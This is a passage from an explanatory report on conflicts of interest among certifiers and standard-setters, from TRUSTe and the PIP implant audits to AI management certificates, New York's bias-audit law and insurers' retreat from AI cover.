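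Most certified sites were trustworthy, but sites with the seal were slightly less likely to be so than sites without it. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* attributes this to adverse selection, in which dubious sites gain the most from looking respectable and a certifier that checks little will approve them. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a rival seal with stricter requirements, performed better.

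Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also said its standards concerned consumers' choice over their personal information. A site could perhaps give visitors that choice and still get a bad safety rating for other reasons.

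A later case supported the charge of lax checking. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the US Federal Trade Commission's claim that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks it had promised. That is less than $200 per missed check, a very small *L*.

### How TÜV Rheinland missed the PIP fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which needed a notified body's approval before they could be sold in the EU. PIP hired the German certification group TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and the design of its gel implants in March 2004. The approved design used a gel from the supplier Nusil, but PIP had been secretly using a different gel since October 2002. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. Some 300,000 women in 65 countries were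 thought to have received the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

TÜV mainly checked PIP's procedures and documents and did not test the implants. By its own count, it carried out thirteen audits, about one a year. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the unapproved gel before they arrived.

PIP's purchasing records showed that it bought none of the approved gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years. PIP deleted its purchases of the other gel from its database but did not hide the gap by inventing purchases of the approved one. TÜV's auditors inspected the purchasing department between 2004 and 2009. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, gives these details in its ruling *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023).

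TÜV replied that finding the shortfall would have meant separating purchases of one gel from many others, allowing for stocks and comparing the result with production. It also argued that rupture rates from 2002 to 2007 were about average for the industry. Those are fair points about a small discrepancy, but a year with no orders is much easier to spot.

The courts disagreed for ten years about whether TÜV was liable:

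| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV must pay €3,400 each to 1,700 women while experts assess their injuries |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV met its obligations |
| 2017 | Court of Justice of the EU | Notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act on signs that a device breaks the rules |
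| 2018 | Cour de cassation | TÜV should have investigated further, because its subcontractor said it had checked the records |
| 2021 | Three appeal courts | Versailles clears TÜV; Aix finds it at fault; Paris finds it partly liable from September 2006 |
| 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV breached its duties; the Lyon appeal court must decide what remains, including compensation |

Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV had to pay the women €5.8 million before the 2015 judgment cleared it. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) covers the 2018 ruling. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) said surprise inspections would necessarily have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP, and that its legal role was to verify procedures.

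Liability that takes this long to establish is a weak deterrent. The final finding of fault came about 19 years after the auditors should have noticed the missing purchases. At an interest rate of 5%, €1 million payable in 19 years is worth about €400,000 today. The 2017 ruling may also give certifiers a reason not to look, since the duty to investigate begins only when there are signs of a problem. The French courts limited this incentive by counting what was in the records the auditors had checked.

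It is less clear that TÜV missed the fraud because PIP was paying it. In a second 2023 ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*, the Cour de cassation held that auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had played down problems they found and that the subsidiary had gradually grown closer to PIP. According to TÜV's grounds of appeal, the Paris court noted that two auditors also handled certification fees, and that PIP got a 31% discount on a training course because an auditor attended it. TÜV argued that none of this showed a lack of independence, and that most of it dated from after 2006. The evidence fits a trusting relationship at least as well as a deliberate exchange of leniency for fees.

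The EU was already revising its medical device rules, and Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case heavily influenced the revision. The regulation adopted in 2017 required notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year and to make a surprise visit at least once every five years. A lead auditor generally could not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. For the riskiest devices, auditors also had to check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matched the number of finished products, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

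### What keeps certifiers honest

Certifiers do sometimes give failing results to the clients who pay them. Even under Gujarat's old rules, auditors reported about 17% of readings as above the limit. They may have been protecting their licences, or some may have been honest regardless of the consequences.

Kosher food certification is a more encouraging case. Fraud in kosher meat was common in American cities in the early twentieth century. The legal scholar Timothy Lytton gives competition over reputation much of the credit for making the industry more reliable. Observant customers care whether the certificate is true, and certifiers depend on one another because a product approved by one often contains ingredients approved by another. A careless certifier can therefore lose the trust of its rivals as well as the public. Repeat business supports honesty here because the people buying the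 food want strict checks.

Arthur Andersen's stake in its reputation as an auditor did not protect Enron's investors. The firm earned $52 million from Enron in 2000 and collapsed in 2002 after the energy company's fraud came to light. The firm had far more to lose than it earned from Enron, but its Houston partners depended on that one client, while tens of thousands of colleagues elsewhere bore the risk. The model represents a certifier as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out this conflict. A large certifier can have a great deal to lose and still employ an auditor whose career depends on keeping one client happy.

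Supervision seems to work when the supervisor checks the work itself. Gujarat's regular recertification of auditors did not prevent false reports, but the new rules, which included surprise measurements, prevented most of them. A valuable job or licence encourages good behaviour only if there is a real risk of losing it. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

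### Lenient checks and weak standards

The Gujarat trial changed the auditors' incentives but kept the pollution limits the same, so it measured how strictly auditors applied a fixed standard, not whether certifiers would lobby for a looser one. The same is true of the research on emission tests and factory audits. TRUSTe is harder to classify because it both wrote the requirements and checked the websites. If a bad site had a seal, TRUSTe might have checked it poorly or set requirements that were too weak.

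Lenient checking can also weaken the effect of a stricter standard. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its limits on vehicle emissions, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. If a standards committee adopted a two-point limit on unequal error rates, lenient checking could remove much of its effect in the same way.

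Certifiers that can apply a strict standard loosely have less reason to oppose it. They might still prefer vague requirements, because a false pass is harder to prove when the standard sets no numerical threshold. None of these studies tested whether certifiers act on that preference when they help draft a standard.

Certifiers have a more direct interest in the standards for their own work, because a standard that requires little of auditors gives them something to cite in court if they miss a fraud. In the PIP case, TÜV defended itself partly by citing ISO 17021, which sets rules for bodies that certify management systems. It argued that the professional standards required only periodic audits and checks on samples unless there were warning signs. ISO's committee on conformity assessment, in which certifiers take part, wrote ISO 17021. Nobody has shown that certifiers weakened it to protect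 themselves, and the French court did not accept TÜV's defence.

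## How does the market for AI certificates work?

The Lyon company can assess its own hiring software, so the AI Act does not require it to buy anything from a certifier. Certifiers still sell many services it could use. *EN 18286* (2026), an announcement of the new quality management standard by the Swiss certification group SGS, lists training, gap assessments, technical advice, AI testing and readiness reviews against standards that were still in draft. SGS also offered certification to ISO/IEC 42001, but not to EN 18286.

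### What is on sale

In all the schemes below, the company that wants the certificate pays for it. They differ in how many of the other jobs one organisation does.

| Product | Who sets the criteria | Who checks the client | Who issues the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SC 42, with countries voting | A certifier | The same certifier |
| EN 18286 services | JTC 21, with countries voting | Any firm the client hires | The same firm, usually as a report, since the law requires no certificate |
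| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE | Assessors whom IEEE has authorised | IEEE's programme |
| AIUC-1, for AI agents | AIUC, a start-up, with advice from a consortium | AIUC tests the agent, and an auditor it has approved reviews the rest | AIUC |
| HITRUST's AI security certification | HITRUST, a US company | An approved assessor, whose work HITRUST reviews | HITRUST |
| STAR, for cloud and AI services | The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit with corporate members | The client itself or an outside auditor, depending on the level | The Alliance lists it in a public registry |

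In the first two rows, different organizations write the criteria and check compliance, at least on paper. In the AIUC-1 and HITRUST schemes, the scheme owner also decides who gets a certificate. HITRUST can therefore catch a lenient assessor before issuing a certificate, whereas ISO never sees an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But HITRUST also charges the client, so its check has the same conflict of interest as the assessor's.

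### Rules for AI auditors

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO sells it for CHF 159 (ISO, 2025). It adds to ISO 17021, the general rules for certifiers that TÜV cited in its defence in the PIP case. SC 42 wrote both AI standards, and national bodies voted on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 between February and April 2025.

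India's accreditation board for certifiers reproduces many of the clauses in a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The main ones are these:

- An auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training.
- The certifier may not advise the clients it certifies on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits.
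- It may not outsource the audit.
- It needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.
- The certificate must state that it does not entitle the client to label its products or services.

These rules are strict about advice but much looser about fees. A certifier must evaluate its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. Gujarat's original rules for auditors also seemed strong as written, but they did not prevent false reports.

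Insurance could help or do harm. People harmed by a careless audit are more likely to collect damages if the certifier is insured. But insurance also reduces the certifier's own loss when someone exposes a false pass (*L* in the earlier model), unless the insurer responds by raising the certifier's premiums.

A client may tell the certifier that source code, raw data or other records are too sensitive to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the company properly without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This rule is sensible, but it leaves the certifier to judge whether to delay or turn down paid work.

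The experience requirements are looser for now. An auditor normally needs to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits before leading one. For up to two years after the year of publication, three audits of information security management count instead. An auditor could therefore lead the Lyon company's audit in late 2026 without ever having worked on an AI management audit. Some exception of this kind was unavoidable because a new standard starts with no experienced auditors.

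*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the British accountancy institute ICAEW, quotes Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of technology policy and a member of BSI's AI committee. She warns that people sometimes think ISO/IEC 42006 covers every kind of AI audit, when it covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001. An SGS gap assessment against EN 18286 therefore falls outside it. But if the client also buys its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from SGS, the ban on advice applies, and SGS cannot recommend specific fixes for the gaps it finds.

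### How many days does an audit take?

ISO/IEC 42006 also sets how long an audit should last, based mainly on how many people work on AI and the company's role. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the US audit firm Sensiba, gives the figures. If 20 people at the Lyon company work on AI, the first audit takes 4.5 days if the company is an AI developer or provider, 7 days if it is a "producer" responsible for the full life cycle, and 9.5 days if it has several roles.

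The certificate lasts three years, and each of the two yearly follow-up audits takes about a third as long as the original audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. At the illustrative €1,200 a day used earlier, the Lyon company would pay about €9,000, €14,000 or €19,000 over the three years, depending on its role.

A minimum number of audit days protects against one of the problems in Gujarat, where plants paid auditors so little that some probably skipped measurements. A certifier can still win a client by classifying it in the cheaper role, though an accreditation body could catch this because the certifier has to record its reasons for the length of the audit. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body and a seller of these certificates, says it adjusts the base time for the characteristics of the organisation and its AI systems,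 which leaves some more room for judgement.

Published prices are higher than these sums. *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?*, from the compliance software seller ISMS.online, estimates £8,000 to £15,000 for three to five audit days at a British firm with up to 50 staff. That is around £3,000 per audit day, so the estimate probably includes more than the auditor's fee.

### Why refusals are hard to find

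A certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, but it has to keep nearly everything else about its clients confidential. A company that fails an audit and gives up has no certificate, like a company that never applied.

Perhaps few companies formally fail. *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, whose customer service agent holds the certificate, describes a four-step process. The vendor closes the gaps the auditor finds, then addresses weaknesses found in technical tests, all before the final report is written. This could mean that the scheme makes products safer, or that auditors keep going until a paying client passes. Knowing what the auditors found at the start and what the vendor changed would help to tell which, but the number of certificates issued does not.

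### One company with several jobs

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers or issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, describes how the company AIUC writes the criteria, approves the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. AIUC also sells insurance that becomes available with certification. The vendor picks the auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. Because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", the vendor also largely decides what counts as one.

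Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused damage.

Their argument holds if the client buys the insurance as well as the certificate, AIUC bears a real share of the losses, and the harm leads to a claim. An agent that wrongly refunds thousands of customers would probably lead to a claim. Hiring software that ranks older applicants too low often wouldn't, because rejected applicants rarely find out why they were rejected.

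Outside experts and buyers also have some influence. Schellman, the first approved auditor, describes a consortium of more than 60 security executives behind AIUC-1, and Sensiba, another auditor, puts the number at more than 250. Many of them work for companies that buy AI agents and would be harmed if the certificate were worthless. But they can only advise the scheme's owner, whereas a group of countries in SC 42 can outvote other members.

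The Cloud Security Alliance contributes to AIUC-1 and lists AIUC-1 certificates in its own registry. One certificate holder, Fieldguide, makes AI software for audit firms, according to the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc*.

### BSI's joined roles

BSI is involved in nearly every stage of this market. It votes on AI standards and sells them, along with the British edition of the rules for certifiers, which it promotes in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) by pointing to "a new certification market". It also competes in that market. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI advertises audits for AIUC-1 and mentions that three accreditation bodies, from the US, the Netherlands and the UK, have approved it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

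BSI announced the publication of EN 18286 on 23 July 2026 and promoted related services the next day. In the announcement, it said that British experts had led the work together with experts from other national bodies, and that certifiers were among the organisations involved. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) then directed readers to a webinar and promised continued support with standards and assurance.

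The clearest benefit to BSI is early knowledge of a standard. A group whose staff have followed a draft for two years can train its auditors and write its courses before publication, while a certifier that took no part in the drafting has to buy the draft or wait. This gives BSI an advantage over its competitors whether the text is strict or weak.

The committee could not have used EN 18286 to make audits compulsory for hiring software, because the AI Act sets out who must use a notified body. A certifier on the committee could still have pushed for clauses requiring more evidence, which would create more audit work. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone from BSI did so, because the drafting record is closed.

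Accreditation by three bodies is a real safeguard for BSI's audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 limits what BSI can sell to the same client. It may run public courses with generic content, but it may not give tailored advice to a company it certifies. These safeguards apply to BSI's work as a certifier but not to how it votes as a national standards body.

### What certifiers lose when companies check themselves

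The AI Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the market for legally required AI assessments had barely begun a year later. BSI was still preparing to become a notified body, according to its 2025 accounts. In July 2026, SGS was selling "preparation for future conformity assessment activities" to clients who expected to need an assessment later.

Certifiers may never have a market for compulsory checks of hiring software. Suppose 1,000 companies sell this software in the EU, and a compulsory check costs each of them €12,000 over three years. Certifiers would take in €12 million. If the check is voluntary and a fifth of the companies buy a certificate at the same price, certifiers would take in €2.4 million and need another €9.6 million from training, advice and gap assessments to match the compulsory total.

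Advice is easier to sell when the law is vague and the client has to judge its own compliance. The Lyon company might pay someone to tell it whether its two-point limit is defensible, because no notified body will. So certifiers lose only some of their work under self-assessment. A certifier that sells a client only advice also isn't bound by the rules that separate advice from certification.

Certifiers also have more reason to pass clients that should fail when certification is voluntary. A client that fails a compulsory outside check can only try another certifier, but if the certificate is optional, it can also go without one. The certifier is then more likely to lose the client by failing it. Voluntary schemes do not always attract the most careful companies, even though those companies could pass an audit most easily. Websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely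 to be untrustworthy as those without it.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City went further than the EU by requiring an outside audit of hiring software. The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

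The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex, race and ethnicity. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

Employers first have to decide whether the law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A New York employer using the Lyon company's software could argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters give the ranking and the interview equal weight. The Commission's draft guidelines rule out the same argument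 under the EU Act.

Very few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. Separately, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs.

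The published audits are also unlikely to be typical, because an employer that gets a bad result in private has a strong reason to reconsider whether its tool is covered.

Choices about data matter too. JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144*, a commentary on choosing an auditor, criticises auditors who pool data that they should keep separate. An invented example shows what can go wrong:

| Jobs | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
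|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 180 of 500 (36%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 0.92 |

In both kinds of job the software falls below the four-fifths rule of thumb, but the pooled figure looks fine because more of the women applied for the jobs that were easier to get. An inexperienced auditor could make this mistake honestly. Pooling can also hurt an employer, because it may show a gap where none exists. According to the commentary, a company that has published a pooled analysis will struggle to object when an opponent uses one in court.

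*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, and what evidence to collect. When the employer is the auditor's client, it has a say in all of these.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, two research organisations, studied the law in late 2023. Their paper, *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. The paper attributes part of the failure to industry lobbying, which narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common each problem was,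 but the small number of published audits is consistent with the finding about definitions.

### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

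Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. Their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology experts, but hardly used either.

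It mostly waited for complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls were misrouted. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to complain to the employer.

Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or more than half a million dollars a year for a single continuing violation. In the model of certifier incentives, *L* is large but *p* is tiny. Employers therefore risked little by ignoring the law, or by hiring a careless auditor to comply with it.

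The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look into why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations.

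The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. If the department now checks bias audits properly, the city will have a useful natural experiment, with the same law and the same client-paid auditors but a higher chance of exposure.

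### Certificates and dangerous capabilities

Developers of the most advanced models buy certificates too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Because the standard concerns management, the auditor does not have to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. A company with excellent procedures can still build a model with dangerous abilities, though those procedures might make it the first to notice them.

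NABCB's checklist includes a note from ISO 17021 that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not show that a developer has obeyed any law that limits dangerous capabilities.

AIUC-1 comes closer, because its testers send an agent thousands of hostile prompts before certification and test it again every quarter. Its criteria also cover catastrophic misuse, but the requirement is to "implement or document guardrails", according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy controls in the scheme's safety and society sections.

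A successful test is evidence that one product's protections withstood certain attacks on a certain date. It does not show what the underlying model can do without those protections or in another company's product. Testers may also fail to get dangerous help from a model only because they didn't find the right approach. Developers frequently update the models that many agents run on, so a certified agent could be using a new model for almost three months before the next scheduled test.

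## When do commercial interests make a standard stricter?

AIUC's argument that paying for accidents makes an insurer strict is more than a century old. American fire insurers acted on it in the 1890s, when electric lighting was new and often dangerous. At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, the engineer William Henry Merrill inspected electrical installations that UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes as novel and unproven. The fair ended without a major electrical fire. Merrill then opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*. The trade magazine Electronic Design describes the laboratory as a bureau of the fire insurers' national board. It grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes safety standards and tests products against them.

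Suppose an insurer expects to cover 50 electrical fires a year at $20,000 each. A wiring standard that prevents ten of them saves the insurer $200,000 a year until competition forces premiums down, while builders and manufacturers pay to comply. Insurers can therefore ask for strict rules at little cost to themselves. They have done so repeatedly, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in 1896, and car insurers fund an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades.

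### Private and public standards compared

In *Setting Safety Standards*, the political scientist Ross Cheit (1990) tested the common belief that private safety standards are weaker than government ones. He compared four private American standards, each with a government standard for the same hazard. He deliberately chose private bodies with good reputations and left out trade associations, so his results show what private standard-setting can achieve rather than what it typically achieves.

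Reliable figures for costs and benefits did not exist, so Cheit used a rough test he called the "zone of reasonableness". A standard was reasonable if credible evidence suggested that its benefits were more than trivial and its costs did not greatly exceed them.

| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevator explosions | Too lax | Reasonable |
| Aircraft fires | Too strict | Too strict |
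| Woodstoves | Reasonable | Too strict |
| Gas space heaters | Reasonable | Reasonable |

The private standard for grain elevators was weak, as private standards are commonly believed to be. Grain dust causes the worst explosions, but the industry's association opposed rules on cleaning it up, and the standard from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) barely dealt with it. On aircraft fires, however, the NFPA required even more than the federal regulator did, for very little extra safety.

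Cheit explains that companies and people within an industry have different interests. The airline representative on the aircraft committee worked in his company's engineering and safety department and sometimes took positions that his superiors opposed. The committee never explicitly discussed costs. Elsewhere, insurers pressed UL to tighten its rules for metal chimneys, and companies that sold dust-control equipment argued for cleaner grain elevators. UL's own engineers wrote its standards, so no single manufacturer could veto a clause.

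UL had a commercial reason to enforce its standards, since it earned fees from inspections and risked lawsuits if a labelled product did not comply. It inspected factories at least four times a year, even those with good records. But a testing laboratory also needs products to test, which gives it a reason not to ban them. Some staff at the gas industry's laboratory wanted to ban unvented space heaters, yet the laboratory kept certifying them.

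Government was also partly responsible for the heater result. The private committee refused to require an inexpensive oxygen sensor until the federal consumer safety agency did, and Cheit credits the agency with other improvements to the private standard. The study shows that private standards are not always weaker than public ones, but it cannot establish how often they are strict, because it covers only four pairs and relies on one researcher's judgment of what was reasonable.

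### When a large company prefers the tougher standard

A company may also want a strict standard because it will hurt a competitor more than it hurts the company itself. Suppose two companies sell hiring software, one to 900 customers and the other to 100, and each customer brings in €2,000 a year in profit before compliance costs. A new standard requires tests that cost the same however many customers a company has. If the smaller company can't afford them, it closes and its customers move to the larger one, which might then raise its price by €300.

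| Yearly cost of the tests | What the small company does | Change in the large company's profit at the old price | Change if it raises its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | Stays, with half its profit | −€100,000 | Not possible while the rival remains |
| €300,000 | Closes | −€100,000 | +€200,000 |
| €600,000 | Closes | −€400,000 | −€100,000 |

If the large company keeps its old price, it never gains from the tougher standard. The small company closes only if the tests cost more than the €200,000 it earns, so the large company always spends more on the tests than it gains from the extra customers. If the large company can raise its price, it prefers the tougher standard when the tests cost between €200,000 and €500,000.

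If a large company already runs the tests that a standard requires, the standard adds nothing to its costs. The company then gains if the standard puts a rival out of business, even if it doesn't raise its own prices. A company's support for a rule it already meets is therefore weak evidence that it wants safer products.

The example assumes that the small company cannot ignore the standard, so the tactic works best when a law or important customers require compliance. The tactic also depends on the cost being fixed, because a test that cost €100 per customer would reduce both companies' profits by the same proportion.

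The calculation leaves out the effect on job applicants. They benefit if the tests catch unfair rankings, whatever the large company's motive was. But if the tests only produce paperwork, employers pay €300 more and applicants gain nothing.

### A safety code used against a competitor

A company can also use an existing safety code against a rival by influencing how a committee interprets it. The US Supreme Court described such a case in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The society's boiler code, which 46 states had adopted, requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

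McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. A McDonnell vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer.

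ASME's staff sent the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself. He treated the reply as unofficial, which let him avoid showing it to the full subcommittee. He warned in it that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead, and McDonnell instructed its sales staff to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

An appeals court pointed out that the warning, though it sounded cautious, was flawed because a device set high enough on the boiler can delay and still cut off the fuel in time. In 1972 ASME told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. Hydrolevel eventually kept only its lawsuit and sold its other assets for salvage value. The Supreme Court held ASME liable because James and Hardin had used ASME's authority, even if they did so only for their own or their employers'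 benefit.

Their interpretation made the code stricter, but boiler owners lost a choice of product without any clear gain in safety. Hardin's part in it also shows that working for an insurer does not guarantee good faith.

Cheit thinks companies are more likely to abuse the interpretation of a standard than its drafting, because fewer outsiders watch the interpretation. The draft risk management standard for AI could be open to the same abuse, because a company that helped interpret "state of the art" could define the term to mean its own method.

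### Lawsuits and shared reputations

Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to want strict standards, since safer products should lead to fewer claims and cheaper insurance. But Cheit found that the same fear could make committees avoid improvements:

- The space heater committee worried that if it required the oxygen sensor, manufacturers would get the blame whenever a sensor failed.
- UL hesitated to tighten its chimney standard because lawyers could cite the change as proof that hundreds of thousands of existing chimneys were unsafe.
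- Committees avoided planning for misuse, because a manufacturer that had foreseen it could lose a defence in court.
- The NFPA put some operating rules in appendices, where they were not mandatory.

Fear of liability might also help explain the optional annex on fundamental rights in the draft of EN 18286, though there is no evidence that it does.

A shared reputation can be a stronger incentive. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators feared that another accident at any plant could threaten them all. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, credited it with making plants safer, but it was also backed by a federal regulator that could shut a plant down.

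After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry set up a safety programme that at first had no outside checks or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. Fear for the industry's reputation was a weak incentive because each member paid for its own precautions but shared the benefit, so it could save money by leaving the effort to others.

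AIUC makes the reputation argument for AI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC estimates that a catastrophe could do about $100 billion in direct damage but cost trillions if insurers, customers and investors then abandoned AI. As an insurer, AIUC benefits if companies believe this. The estimate only forecasts what companies could lose. It does not show that any of them has supported a stricter standard as a result.

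### Buyers who insist on a certificate

In Cheit's cases, large buyers made supposedly voluntary standards hard to avoid. The retailer J. C. Penney wrote safety standards into its purchase orders. Gas utilities, whose employees had to face customers injured by faulty heaters, generally refused to install or service appliances that the gas industry's laboratory had not certified.

Employers have less reason to insist on fair hiring software, but the threat of discrimination lawsuits could change that. In the United States, rejected applicants are suing the software company Workday (*Mobley v. Workday*). If such cases succeed, employers may start asking for proof of bias testing, and the Lyon company would have a reason to want a standard that makes its proof credible.

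### Most insurers are backing away from AI

For now, many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI damage. That would remove their reason to push for strict standards, because they would no longer pay for AI accidents.

The Insurance Services Office, an American company unrelated to the standards body ISO, publishes standard policy wording, including three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that some exclusions took effect as early as January.

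An insurer that has permission to exclude AI from its policies may not do so. AIG, for example, has filed for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Still, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

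Hiring software is a partial exception. CSIS reproduces a survey of 14 AI risks across eight types of corporate insurance, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But employers can still insure against discrimination claims over AI hiring tools. An insurer that sells this cover has a reason to ask whether anyone has tested the software, though a weak one if few rejected applicants sue.

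A few specialist insurers go further. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with its client and pays out if the AI performs worse, so its contracts contain the kind of number that the European standards leave out. Beazley asks about a client's AI governance before providing cover. But CSIS describes the specialist market as small, with cover of at most $25 million to $50 million per client.

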